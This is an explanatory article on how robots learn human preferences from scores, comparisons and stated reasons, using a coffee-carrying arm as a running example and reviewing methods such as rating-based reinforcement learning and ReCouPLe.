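# Learning human preferences for robots from explanations and from scores

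## How a robot learns what people want

Reward learning is the study, within robotics and machine learning, of how a robot can infer what behaviour people want from what they do or say. A person can demonstrate a task, rate what the robot did, or pick the better of two attempts. People can also explain their judgments, and large language models have made these explanations far easier for robots to use. Scores and explanations provide different information, and researchers disagree about how much of each a robot needs.

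In reinforcement learning, a standard way for robots to learn skills, a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. Somebody has to supply the reward function, the rule that scores each run of behaviour by how good it is. Anything this rule leaves out has no effect on what the robot learns.

Engineers often write the rule by hand, usually by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight teams that described their process in publications. All eight wrote a weighted sum of a few measurements, then adjusted it until the car drove acceptably. Even with the right measurements, it is easy to get the weights wrong, an error that *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls misweighting. In one of its traffic simulations, too small a penalty on changing lanes led to bad driving but too small a penalty on acceleration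 did no harm, a difference that a designer would have had trouble guessing.

Expertise also helps less than one would hope. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked eleven specialists in reinforcement learning to weight eight measurements for a simulated lunar lander. Five worked from videos and reward totals alone. They changed their weights about 50 times on average, and landers trained on their final weights touched down on the pad in 20% of trials. The other six also saw a figure for how well their weights agreed with an expert's choices between pairs of videos, and their landers reached 63%. The groups were tiny and results varied widely within each, but even the better group needed 44 adjustments, and the figure that helped them was based on an expert's choices.

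Robots may not need to learn from human judgements, because a language model can now write the rule instead. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four tasks for a simulated humanoid. The hand-written rules that came with the tasks led to success in 8% of attempts. The paper's own system, in which a model writes reward code and revises it using videos of the resulting behaviour, succeeded in 42%. But the system still depends on a written instruction. An earlier program, Eureka, also worked from the instruction but did not use the resulting behaviour to check its code, and its humanoid delivered a package by throwing it. A person had to specify that the package should be pushed. People therefore still have to contribute, though in words rather than code, and the problem of what to ask them remains.

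### The coffee robot

A common example is a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee past a laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulate it with four factors for the robot to take into account: its distance from the laptop, its distance from the person, its height above the table and how upright it holds the cup. A simpler version has only two, the distance from the laptop and the time the trip takes. Suppose a person watches three runs and gives each a mark out of 10.

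| Trajectory | Distance kept from laptop | Duration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 cm | 20 seconds | 8 |
| B | 10 cm | 12 seconds | 5 |
| C | 30 cm | 16 seconds | 6 |

Each run is a trajectory, meaning one complete piece of robot behaviour that a person can watch and judge. Distance and duration are features, or measurable properties of a trajectory. A weight sets how much one unit of a feature counts. The simplest reward function, which researchers call linear, multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

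reward = (distance weight × distance) + (time weight × duration)

For most people the time weight will be negative, since they want their coffee soon. The ratio of the two weights gives the trade-off, which here is the number of extra seconds a person would accept for each extra centimetre of clearance. People don't know these numbers themselves, so the robot has to estimate them.

The same person can give the robot three kinds of data about these trips. The marks in the table are scores, which each rate a single trajectory with a number. "A over B" is a comparison, a choice of the better of two trajectories. "B went too close to my laptop" is an explanation. In this example, the three scores are enough to solve for both weights. The comparison provides less information. A keeps 50 cm more distance than B and takes 8 seconds longer, so the choice shows at most that this person thinks the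 extra distance is worth the extra time. The explanation identifies the laptop as the concern but doesn't specify how many extra seconds the person would accept to keep it safe.

A is the slowest trajectory as well as the one farthest from the laptop, so a learner that sees A win the comparison could wrongly conclude that this person likes slow robots, a mistake known as causal confusion. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, describe a similar problem with demonstrations. If a person guides the cup around the laptop once, the robot can't rule out that they want the cup upright or simply like curved paths. The researchers also point out that in most real tasks, designers cannot list in advance every feature that might matter. A robot can instead learn from raw measurements of its surroundings, but then many more rules fit the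 same behaviour, and it needs far more data to choose between them.

Even with a good list of features, a person who teaches a robot several things at once will neglect some of them. Merker and colleagues call a neglected feature underspecified, meaning that the person cares about it but the data so far don't determine its weight.

### From rewards to choices

To learn from a comparison, a robot needs a link between rewards, which it cannot observe, and choices, which it can. The usual link is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two trajectories, then

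P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If we treat the scores in the table as rewards, A has 8 and B has 5, a difference of 3. Since e^−3 is about 0.05, the probability that the person picks A is 1 / 1.05, or roughly 95%. Two trajectories with equal rewards would give 50%. The probability depends only on the difference, so rewards of 108 and 105 would also give 95%, and we cannot tell from comparisons how good a trajectory is in absolute terms.

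The robot uses the formula to infer the weights from the person's choices. It considers many possible sets of weights, computes how probable each set makes the person's actual choices, and shifts its belief towards the sets that make those choices more probable. Merker and colleagues update a probability distribution over weights after every answer. Muslimani and colleagues describe a common alternative, which adjusts a single reward function to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability of each actual choice. If the person chose A, the penalty is about 0.05 for a reward function that puts A ahead by 3 and about 3.05 for one that puts B ahead by 3.

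The formula assumes that people usually choose the better option but make random mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a more general version, which multiplies the rewards by a number for how reliably the person chooses. At zero the person picks at random, and at very high values they almost always pick the better option. If the number is one third, the difference of 3 between A and B gives a 73% chance of choosing A instead of 95%. A robot that sees someone choose A about three times in four therefore cannot tell whether the person mildly prefers A or strongly prefers it but chooses carelessly. The paper adds that people also make systematic errors, for instance when the wording of a question sways them, which random mistakes do not account for.

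### What counts as an explanation

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) note in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, a study of chatbots, that a comparison does not show why a person preferred one option or how strongly, and that it leaves no room for concerns the question did not raise. Explanations can fill some of these gaps, but "explanation" can mean several different things.

People can give reasons for their choices, such as "B went too close to my laptop." *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) collects such reasons. A person watches two clips of a robot moving along a corridor among people, picks one, and may type a sentence about why. In one example, the person liked that the robot stayed farther from people and walls and moved more slowly. A language model turned this into two entries: distance to humans, high, good; speed, low, good. The entries identify features and directions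 but contain no quantities, so a learner could not tell from them how much delay the person would accept in exchange for more distance.

A person can also tell the robot how much each thing matters without referring to a particular run, as in "I care a lot about the laptop and only a little about the time." This gives the robot direct information about the weights. When a person instead corrects the robot by saying what it should have done, such as going round the back of the desk, the robot has to infer why. People can also make corrections by hand. In *Optimal Transport for Correctional Learning* (2023), when a person's corrections take the arm farther from the laptop, the learner raises the weight on that distance. A person can also give a general rule, such as "never carry drinks over electronics", which applies even to rooms and gadgets the robot has not yet encountered. *Mapping out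 the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the housework example that certain wooden surfaces always need a special cleaner.

Which of these is most useful depends on how closely the person will supervise the robot. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) simulated a speaker who helps a listener choose mushrooms. When only the current choice counted, naming the mushroom to pick worked best. As the number of later, unsupervised choices grew, describing which colours and textures were good or bad became more useful. Similarly, a person standing beside the coffee robot can get by with "left a bit", but should tell it about the laptop before leaving it alone for a week.

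In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), Sumers, Ho and colleagues had 104 pairs of people play a game in which one steered a robot towards coloured shapes and the other, who knew what the shapes were worth, sent messages in their own words after each round. Plain praise or criticism appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions of what was valuable in 34%, and statements of what the player should have done in 6%. Descriptions came mostly early on, and praise took over as the players improved. Corrections were probably rare partly because naming a good shape in this game is easier than spelling out the best route. Still, the 63% is a reason to expect less from feedback in language, because a comment like "Good job" tells a robot about as much as a high score would.

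Robots can also give explanations to people. Merker and colleagues had their robot tell people which feature it was unsure about before asking them to choose between two trajectories. In a study with 12 participants, this improved the reward function that the robot learned, and people found the questions easier. The researchers set the participants' goals, so the study measured how well people direct their attention, not whether they know what they want. In simulation, however, the benefit eventually stopped, because answers that concerned only the named feature taught the robot about that feature but not how to balance it against the rest. One participant in the study was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

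### Preferences and values

A preference, in the sense this field borrows from economics, is a ranking of one option over another. A value is a lasting concern that produces many preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a machine that learns only the preferences will often be wrong about what they want in new situations. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) likewise criticises AI developers for using preferences in place of values.

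The coffee robot shows why the motive behind a choice might matter. A person may choose A over B because they fear for their property, or because a metal arm next to the keyboard breaks their concentration. Both motives lead to the same choice here, but if the cup is empty, the first person should be happy with the shortcut while the second still objects. Even the explanation "B went too close to my laptop" doesn't separate the two, because it gives the feature the person dislikes but not the motive.

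Values are also hard to read off single choices, and Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have a neat numerical example. A driver cares about efficiency twice as much as about sustainability. The city route rates −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway rates −2.1 and −1.2. With efficiency counted double, the city comes to −5.6 and the motorway to −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway. An observer who saw only this choice might well conclude that sustainability came first. (The "twice" depends on the units, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn.)

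Asking people to name their values can also leave it unclear what they want, because people use the same word to mean different things. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 people's written wishes for AI systems and found that 49% asked for truthfulness, more than for any other value. Some of them meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted the machine to voice unpopular views. Similarly, someone who tells a robot to "be careful" could mean that it should move slowly, keep its distance or be gentle.

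A deeper objection to weights is that a weighted sum assumes any value can be traded for any other at some rate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that this holds for a choice between, say, political freedom and material security. The assumption seems harmless enough for centimetres and seconds on a desk.

### What is in dispute

Defenders of scores and comparisons argue that numbers take little effort to give and that they specify trade-offs, which words rarely do. Others want people to give a reason with each choice, because a choice alone doesn't show why the person made it. Another proposal is to let people name the criteria themselves and then compare trajectories on each one, so that "careful" means what the user intends. The most ambitious position is that a robot could learn from words without any scores.

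The choice between these positions depends largely on how much explanations add when both approaches get the same amount of data and human effort, whether people's stated reasons match what drives their choices, and, when they do, whether machines interpret those reasons correctly.

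## The case for learning from scores and comparisons

Scores have strong practical advantages. A person only has to watch a few seconds of robot behaviour and press a key. Researchers can pool answers from many people without checking that they all mean the same thing by "careful". People judge what the robot did, so they can't endorse a rule that sounds good but that they would dislike in practice. The learning algorithm can also use the scores directly, without a language model that might misread them.

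Comparisons have the same advantages, and sometimes they can be produced without asking anyone to compare attempts. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) takes recordings of real robots, pairs a successful attempt at a task with a failed one, and labels the success as preferred.

Scores can also give an exact trade-off, as the coffee example shows.

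### Solving the coffee example

Suppose we measure the coffee robot's clearance from the laptop in units of 10 cm and add a constant, c, for the person's general level of marking:

reward = a × clearance − b × seconds + c

Trajectory A had a clearance of 6 units, took 20 seconds and scored 8. B had a clearance of 1 unit, took 12 seconds and scored 5, and C had a clearance of 3 units, took 16 seconds and scored 6. Subtracting B's equation from A's removes c and leaves 5a − 8b = 3. Subtracting B's from C's leaves 2a − 4b = 1. Solving these gives a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 7. An extra 10 cm of clearance raises the score by one point and an extra second lowers it by a quarter of a point, so this person would accept four extra seconds for 10 cm more clearance.

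Even if the answer is free of error, the comparison "A over B" shows only that 5a is greater than 8b, so a is greater than 1.6b. The person might accept at most two seconds for 10 cm, or as much as a minute. Ranking all three trajectories raises the minimum to two seconds but sets no maximum, because the person preferred the slower trajectory in every pair.

However, the exact answer from the scores is sensitive to small changes in them. If the person had given C a 7 instead of a 6, the same equations would give a = −1 and b = −1, meaning that the person prefers coffee to be carried close to the laptop and to arrive later. A one-point change can have this effect because clearance and duration rose almost in step across the three trajectories. A fourth trajectory, D, with 60 cm of clearance and a duration of 12 seconds, would help a great deal, since it differs from A only in time and from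 B only in clearance. The original weights would give D a 10. If the person gave it a 9, A, B and D together would still show that they like clearance and dislike delay, though the trade-off would be 6.4 seconds instead of four. The choice of trajectories can therefore matter as much as the number of scores.

### Rating-based reinforcement learning

Real tasks need many more scores, and a learner that allows for mistakes in them. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) propose a method in which people sort short video clips into a few classes, such as bad, fair and good. One reason they give for preferring this to comparisons is that a person comparing two terrible clips can say which is better but not that both are terrible.

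The program first predicts a reward for each moment of a clip and adds these up. It then rescales the totals so that the worst clip has 0 and the best has 1, and divides this range into classes. If the person called five of ten clips bad, three fair and two good, the program sorts the clips by predicted total and puts the boundaries after the fifth and the eighth. The probability that the person gives a clip a particular rating is then proportional to

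e^(−k × (R − lower) × (R − upper))

Here R is the clip's rescaled total, "lower" and "upper" are the boundaries of the class, and k reflects how consistently the person rates. The probability is highest when R is midway between the boundaries. With five equal classes and k = 30, a clip in the exact middle of the range has a 62% chance of the middle rating and a 19% chance of each neighbouring one. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to make the person's ratings more probable, much as it does with comparisons. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses the same kind of ratings with a different training method.

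White and colleagues tested the method with 20 people, who taught simulated figures to run, swim or do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order. They gave about 14 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 comparisons. They found rating less demanding, but they liked the two methods equally. For running and swimming, where the researchers could measure success, ratings led to similar or better results than comparisons did.

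The difference in speed is less impressive than it looks, because each comparison involves two clips, and people got through more clips per minute when comparing than when rating. Raters also had only two classes to choose from, which is easier than giving a mark out of 10. By contrast, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, found that comparisons were typically faster and less noisy than scores in a variety of tasks on Amazon's crowdwork site.

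More rating classes give more detail, up to a point. When a member of White's team rated clips of the running figure, three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. With simulated raters, the best number varied by task. A walking figure learned best from five or six classes, while adding classes made the results worse for a four-legged figure.

Sorting a list of scores turns it into comparisons, but scores are guaranteed to contain at least as much information only if people make the same kind of errors in both. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out this condition and reports experiments in which it did not hold. Shah and colleagues found that comparisons gave more accurate estimates when the noise in them was low enough. Defenders of numbers therefore have no general reason to favour scores over comparisons, or the reverse.

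### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A single comparison contains little information, so a robot should choose its questions well. In active learning, it picks the question whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most.

A simple version of this idea can produce questions that people can't answer reliably. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) describe a robot learning how fast a person wants it to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. To split the range in half, the robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. They also prove that one popular selection rule gives its highest possible rating to a question with two identical trajectories.

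Their solution is to measure a question's value as

information gained = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's expected uncertainty when answering

A good question is easy for the person to answer but hard for the robot to predict. Suppose the coffee robot has learned that each extra second is 0.25 points worse for this person, but assigns equal probability to their accepting at most two or at most six extra seconds for 10 cm more clearance. It could offer 10 cm more clearance for four more seconds. Either kind of person would find this a close choice and, by the choice formula from the previous section, pick their preferred option only 62% of the time. The answer would provide about 0.04 bits of information, where one bit would be enough to identify which kind of person they are. If the robot instead offers 60 cm for 24 seconds, the rate of exchange is the same, but the gap in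 points between the options is six times as large. Each kind of person now picks their preferred option 95% of the time, and the answer provides about 0.72 bits.

Bıyık and colleagues also give each question a penalty, based for example on the time it takes to answer, and have the robot stop when the penalty outweighs the value of every remaining question. In simulations, their robot learned faster than one using the older rule. People also found its questions easier.

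A robot that has already watched some demonstrations can do better still. Merker and colleagues sort the features into those the person taught well, those the person neglected and those irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the first group, discards its estimates for the neglected features and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then asks mainly about the neglected features. In simulation, this method beat a standard active learner by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

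But efficient questions can confuse people about what the robot knows. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative pair of trajectories to show a person might include one in which the robot carries the dishes high and never stacks them, so the person concludes that it still doesn't know about stacking. When the researchers had the robot also consider what its questions would suggest to the person, it learned just as quickly, and people had a better idea of what it knew.

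These methods can learn something useful from a few answers. *CRED* (2026) designs the surroundings for a question as well as choosing the trajectories. In its user study, people answered only six questions per task, and the researchers then ran the learned reward functions on physical robots.

### When people use the scale differently

One person may give an 8 to a trajectory that another gives a 6. This often does no harm when the robot learns from only one person's scores. If a harsher scorer gave all three coffee trajectories two points less, c would fall from 7 to 5 and both weights would stay the same. If someone spread their scores twice as widely, both weights would double, and the trade-off would still be four seconds for 10 cm.

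Pooling scores from different people causes more trouble. Suppose our original marker scored A and C, and B was scored by someone who has the same priorities but marks everything two points higher. A, B and C would then score 8, 7 and 6, and the equations would give a trade-off of 1.7 seconds. Pooling scores is therefore less easy than it seems, unless the learner keeps track of who gave which score.

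The class boundaries in White and colleagues' method are one way to do this. The boundary for "good" is high for someone who calls only two clips in ten good, and low for a generous rater. In their study each person trained a separate learner, so the boundaries fitted that person. Pooled ratings would need a separate set of boundaries for each rater. The boundaries do not help if a person's standards change as they get tired, which the researchers acknowledge as an open problem.

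Comparisons avoid the issue because they need no scale. They can also separate two clips that a rater would put in the same class. White and colleagues suggest using ratings for fast early learning and comparisons for fine adjustments later.

### When choices do not follow summed reward

Most methods that learn from comparisons between clips assume that people favour the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In another, a car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because it ends before any penalty, while the second includes a penalty for the scrape, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

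The researchers propose that people instead respond to regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fell short of the best available. When actions have predictable results,

regret = best total possible from the start − (reward during the clip + best total possible from the end)

The clip of the car heading for the wall has high regret because the car's prospects are far worse at the end than at the start, while the clip of the scraped car has none if the car took the best actions available in a bad situation.

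To test this, the researchers taught people a delivery game on a grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50 and each move usually lost a point or two. Fifty people then made 1,812 choices between pairs of short clips. Regret predicted these choices better than summed reward did, with an average log loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means regret typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the choice a person made, compared with about 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. Neither model predicts individual choices well, even when the researchers know exactly what people are trying to achieve.

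With about 180 choices or more, both models always led to near-perfect driving, which is an argument for the simpler one, summed reward. Regret had the advantage mainly with smaller sets. But summed reward needed extra comparisons in which one clip ended early. If all clips have the same number of moves, adding a constant to the reward for every move changes no comparison, so the comparisons can't determine whether a move loses a point or earns one. If the learned reward gives a point for each move, the vehicle will drive around forever. The team collected the extra comparisons to prevent this, and without them summed reward led to worse driving than random moves. Ratings as White and colleagues use them have the same problem with clips of equal length, because rescaling the totals also removes any constant.

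Regret has a weakness too. It assumes that people can recognise the best decision when they see it, which is less likely in tasks they don't know well.

### Changing the people instead of the model

Another response is to keep the learner's assumption and help people give answers that fit it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the same delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026). (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group that they nudged, in one of three ways, towards either summed reward or regret.

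Some people saw each clip's summed reward or regret on the screen while choosing. This tests whether their choices can be influenced at all, but it is impractical because it requires already knowing the reward function. Others learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised with feedback before answering. In the last experiment, only the question differed between groups. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", and the other groups were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for summed reward or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

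The table shows how often people chose the clip that the intended model favours, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers tried to influence.

| What changed | People per group | Agreement with summed reward | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on screen | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
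| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Wording of the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Changing a few words in the question raised agreement with summed reward by ten percentage points with almost no effort, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep using comparisons. It was harder to move answers towards regret, partly because people already leaned that way. People trained for regret also found it harder to concentrate after learning a new game than those trained for summed reward, and the researchers suspect fatigue. In a further experiment with random events in the game, neither new wording significantly moved answers towards its intended model, and one moved them towards the other model.

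The learned reward functions improved in most, but not all, of the experiments. In the original game, people trained on summed reward gave more consistent answers, but the rewards learned from those answers performed comparatively poorly, which the researchers attribute to the problem of the unknown constant. The samples were also small and selective. The team discarded 33 of the 60 people in the wording experiment, mostly because they failed its checks on attention and understanding, and some ordinary robot owners will fail such checks too.

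Teaching people how to answer also carries a risk. On a scale of 1 to 7, people trained on summed reward rated their agreement with the rule at only 4.2, while those trained on regret rated theirs at 6.3. Some people in the summed-reward group were probably giving answers that fitted the model better but their own judgement worse. That does little harm in a game with a known goal, but it matters when the robot is supposed to learn what the person wants.

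### Features that always vary together

More ratings can average out careless marks, and better models can correct for the way people choose. Neither helps when two features always change together. Suppose the room is arranged so that every extra 10 cm of clearance takes exactly two more seconds, and the shortest trip takes 10 seconds. Duration is then 10 + 2 × clearance, and the reward becomes

reward = (a − 2b) × clearance + (c − 10b)

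The scores can determine a − 2b but not a and b separately. If a − 2b is 0.5, the person may have the weights from our example, a = 1 and b = 0.25. They may also have a = 0.5 and b = 0, and not mind waiting. Or they may have a = 0 and b = −0.25, in which case they don't care about the laptop and like slow robots. With a suitable constant, all three reward functions give every trajectory in this room the same score, so no number of perfect ratings or comparisons could tell them apart.

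The confusion does no harm while the room stays as it is, because all three reward functions rank the available trajectories in the same order. If someone moves the desk and opens a quick route well away from the laptop, a robot that has learned to favor slowness will not take that route. Active learning can prevent this if the robot can find a trajectory that separates the features, as D did earlier, or if researchers can rearrange the surroundings. That is not always possible, and partial overlap between features also makes learning harder. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that correlations between values made a driver's priorities harder to learn in a simulation based on Shanghai's roads. The coffee drinker could resolve the confusion by saying "B went too close to my laptop."

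## The case for attaching a reason to each choice

When a person compares trajectories, the robot learns which one they prefer. If they also give a reason, such as the coffee drinker's remark about the laptop, the robot learns why. People who want robots to collect reasons argue that without them, robots often learn the wrong preferences, even from plenty of comparisons.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment around this problem in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. A simulated robot arm faces two cubes of different sizes, one red and one blue, and has to pick up the larger one. In every training comparison, the larger cube is red, and the preferred trajectory is the one that picks it up. A learner that relies on colour therefore predicts these choices as well as one that relies on size. The researchers then swap the colours.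 A learner that relied on size still ranks the trajectories correctly, but one that relied on colour ranks picking up the smaller cube higher.

This is causal confusion, the mistake that could make the coffee robot infer that its owner likes slow trips. It also occurs outside reward learning. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. Programs trained on it can learn to run right instead of going for the coin.

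### High accuracy can hide the mistake

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that testing a learner's choices often doesn't expose its confusion. They trained reward functions for three simulated robots with 52,326 comparisons each. A program answered the comparisons using a known reward function. They then tested the learned rewards on new comparisons and had the robots practise using those rewards.

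| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. In the training data, arms that moved quickly were slightly more likely to be doing well, so the learner attached a small reward to speed. An arm that spins fast enough can earn more that way than by reaching the target. The test comparisons did not reveal the problem because they came from the same kind of trajectories as the training data, which did not include arms spinning at such speeds. Training the robot makes the problem worse because it favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward, often in situations that the comparisons never covered. In some of the experiments, reward functions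 with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

The reaching robot did better as Tien and colleagues removed more of the irrelevant measurements, such as joint angles, from its data. They suggest asking people which features matter, where possible. Human help also improved the scratching robot. It had all the raw measurements needed to work out whether it had scratched the itch but failed to combine them, and it performed much better once the researchers supplied "scratched" as a ready-made feature.

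The feeding robot's mistake is harder to correct with reasons. One of its measurements was how far the spoon was in front of the person's mouth, and nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front. The learner learned that a lower number was always better, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head, where the number is negative. An explanation such as "the spoon got closer to my mouth" might not have helped, because the learner was already using the right measurement and had only learned the wrong relationship between it and the person's preferences.

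### Why more comparisons may not help

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical result about language models that suggests why even 52,326 comparisons can be too few. Even if people judge a chatbot's answers by their substance, a learner will come to favour length if longer answers win more often or tend to have more of the substance people want. Both patterns come from the source of the comparisons, so collecting more from the same source doesn't remove them.

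Moya and colleagues' remedy adds ties instead of reasons. A tie is a pair of answers that are equally good but differ in something irrelevant. To make one, they take a preferred answer, change only its irrelevant features, and label each version as the winner half the time. For the robot arm, a tie could be two trajectories that pick up cubes of the same size but different colours. The learner gains nothing from a tie if it already rates the two versions equally, so they look for ties whose versions it rates very differently. This selection reduced the learner's reliance on irrelevant features by a similar amount with fewer ties.

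Ties are a serious alternative to reasons, because they require nothing more from the person and the learner doesn't have to interpret any language. But somebody has to suspect that colour might mislead the robot, and then vary it while keeping everything that matters the same. In a real kitchen the robot could also be misled by the lighting or the tablecloth, which a designer may not think of. Someone who says "because the cube is larger" rules out colour, lighting and tablecloth together, without having to think of any of them.

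### Turning a reason into a direction

Hwang and colleagues call their method ReCouPLe. It turns trajectories and sentences into lists of numbers of the same length, which can be pictured as arrows in a space with many dimensions. A neural network called the trajectory encoder produces a list v for each trajectory. A language model called T5 produces a list g for the description of the task ("pick up larger cube to target sphere") and a list u for the reason ("cube is larger"). T5 stays fixed, and training changes only the trajectory encoder. To get the reward, the program multiplies the matching entries of v and g and adds up the results, which mathematicians write with a dot:

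reward = v · g

The program then splits v into a part that points along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

part along the reason = ((v · u) / (u · u)) × u

remainder = v − part along the reason

Because these add up to v, the reward also splits into an amount that the reason accounts for and one that it doesn't.

Two-entry lists can show how this works. Suppose the reason is u = (3, 4) and the task is g = (0.4, 0.2). Partway through training, the encoder represents picking up the large red cube as v = (7, 1) and picking up the small blue cube as v = (−1, 7). For the large red cube, v · u = 7 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 25 and u · u = 25, so the part of v along the reason is (3, 4). For the small blue cube, v · u = −1 × 3 + 7 × 4 = 25, so the part along the reason is the same.

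| | Large red cube | Small blue cube |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory, v | (7, 1) | (−1, 7) |
| Part along the reason | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Remainder | (4, −3) | (−4, 3) |
| Reward from the part along the reason | 2 | 2 |
| Reward from the remainder | 1 | −1 |
| Total reward | 3 | 1 |

With total rewards of 3 and 1, the choice formula gives an 88% chance that the person prefers the large red cube. That prediction is right, so ordinary training on comparisons would have little to correct. But the whole difference in reward comes from the remainder, which may well represent the colour.

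ReCouPLe therefore replaces the usual penalty for wrong predictions with two new ones. The first applies the choice formula only to the reward from the part along the reason. That reward is 2 for both cubes, so the prediction is 50% and the penalty is 0.69. The second keeps the remainder neutral by squaring the difference between the rewards that come from it, which gives (1 − (−1))² = 4. To reduce both penalties, the encoder has to represent the trajectories differently. Suppose it now produces (10, 5) for the large red cube and (7, 1) for the small blue one. The total rewards are 5 and 3, so the prediction is still 88%. But the remainder contributes 1 for both cubes, so the entire difference comes from the part along the reason, and the penalties fall to 0.13 and 0.

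A penalty also applies if the part along the reason supplies more than a set share of the reward. Without this penalty, the encoder could represent everything along the reason and leave the remainder empty.

The learner connects the sentence with size because the robot learns several tasks together. T5 has no information about what a large cube looks like in the robot's data, so with the picking task alone, the encoder could satisfy the penalties just as well by putting redness along the reason's direction. But when the robot learns to place a cube in a bin, the larger cube is always blue. The reason is the same sentence in both tasks, so it gives the same direction. If the encoder put redness there, it would predict the picking choices correctly and the placing choices incorrectly, whereas size works for both. A learner without reasons can fit the choices in both tasks by treating red as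 good for picking and bad for placing. The shared reason makes that much harder, because it ties the choices in both tasks to one cause.

The sentence and the variety of tasks therefore work together. The robot learned at least two tasks at once in all the results that Hwang and colleagues report for their method, so the experiments don't show how much a reason would help a robot that learns only one.

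### What happened when the colours changed

The researchers generated 1,000 comparisons for each task and measured reward accuracy, the share of new trajectory pairs in which the learned reward is higher for the preferred trajectory. When the robot learned picking and placing together and the colours matched those in training, every version of the learner scored at least 94%. The table shows the accuracy after the colour swap.

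| How the learner trained | Picking, with two tasks | Placing, with two tasks | Picking, with four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only, each task separately | 54.0% | 83.0% | 54.0% |
| Comparisons only, tasks together | 60.0% | 82.0% | 70.7% |
| Reasons as an extra penalty | 62.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82.0% | 94.0% | 77.3% |
| ReCouPLe, relaxed version | 63.3% | 80.7% | 60.0% |

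Training only on comparisons from the picking task gave 54% accuracy, barely better than chance. Training on both tasks together gave 60%, which is a fairer baseline because ReCouPLe also uses both. The strict version of ReCouPLe reached 82%, a large improvement over that baseline.

Adding the reasons only as an extra penalty achieved almost nothing. The penalty applies unless the preferred trajectory also ranks higher along the reason. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) also uses an extra penalty, with reason tags from a fixed list. Such a penalty teaches the learner that size matters but doesn't stop colour from mattering as well. Requiring the remainder to be neutral does prevent this. When Hwang and colleagues removed that requirement from their method, average accuracy across the two tasks fell from 87.2%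 to 72.6%.

The relaxed version in the table requires only that the part along the reason account for more of the difference between the trajectories than the remainder does, so the remainder need not be neutral. With the cubes, this allowed colour too much influence.

Reasons helped less when the robot learned four tasks. In picking, the strict version led by less than seven points, and in a task that involved pulling the cube it did worse than comparisons alone, with 86.0% against 90.7%. This may be partly because extra tasks with different colours, like reasons, make it harder to rely on colour.

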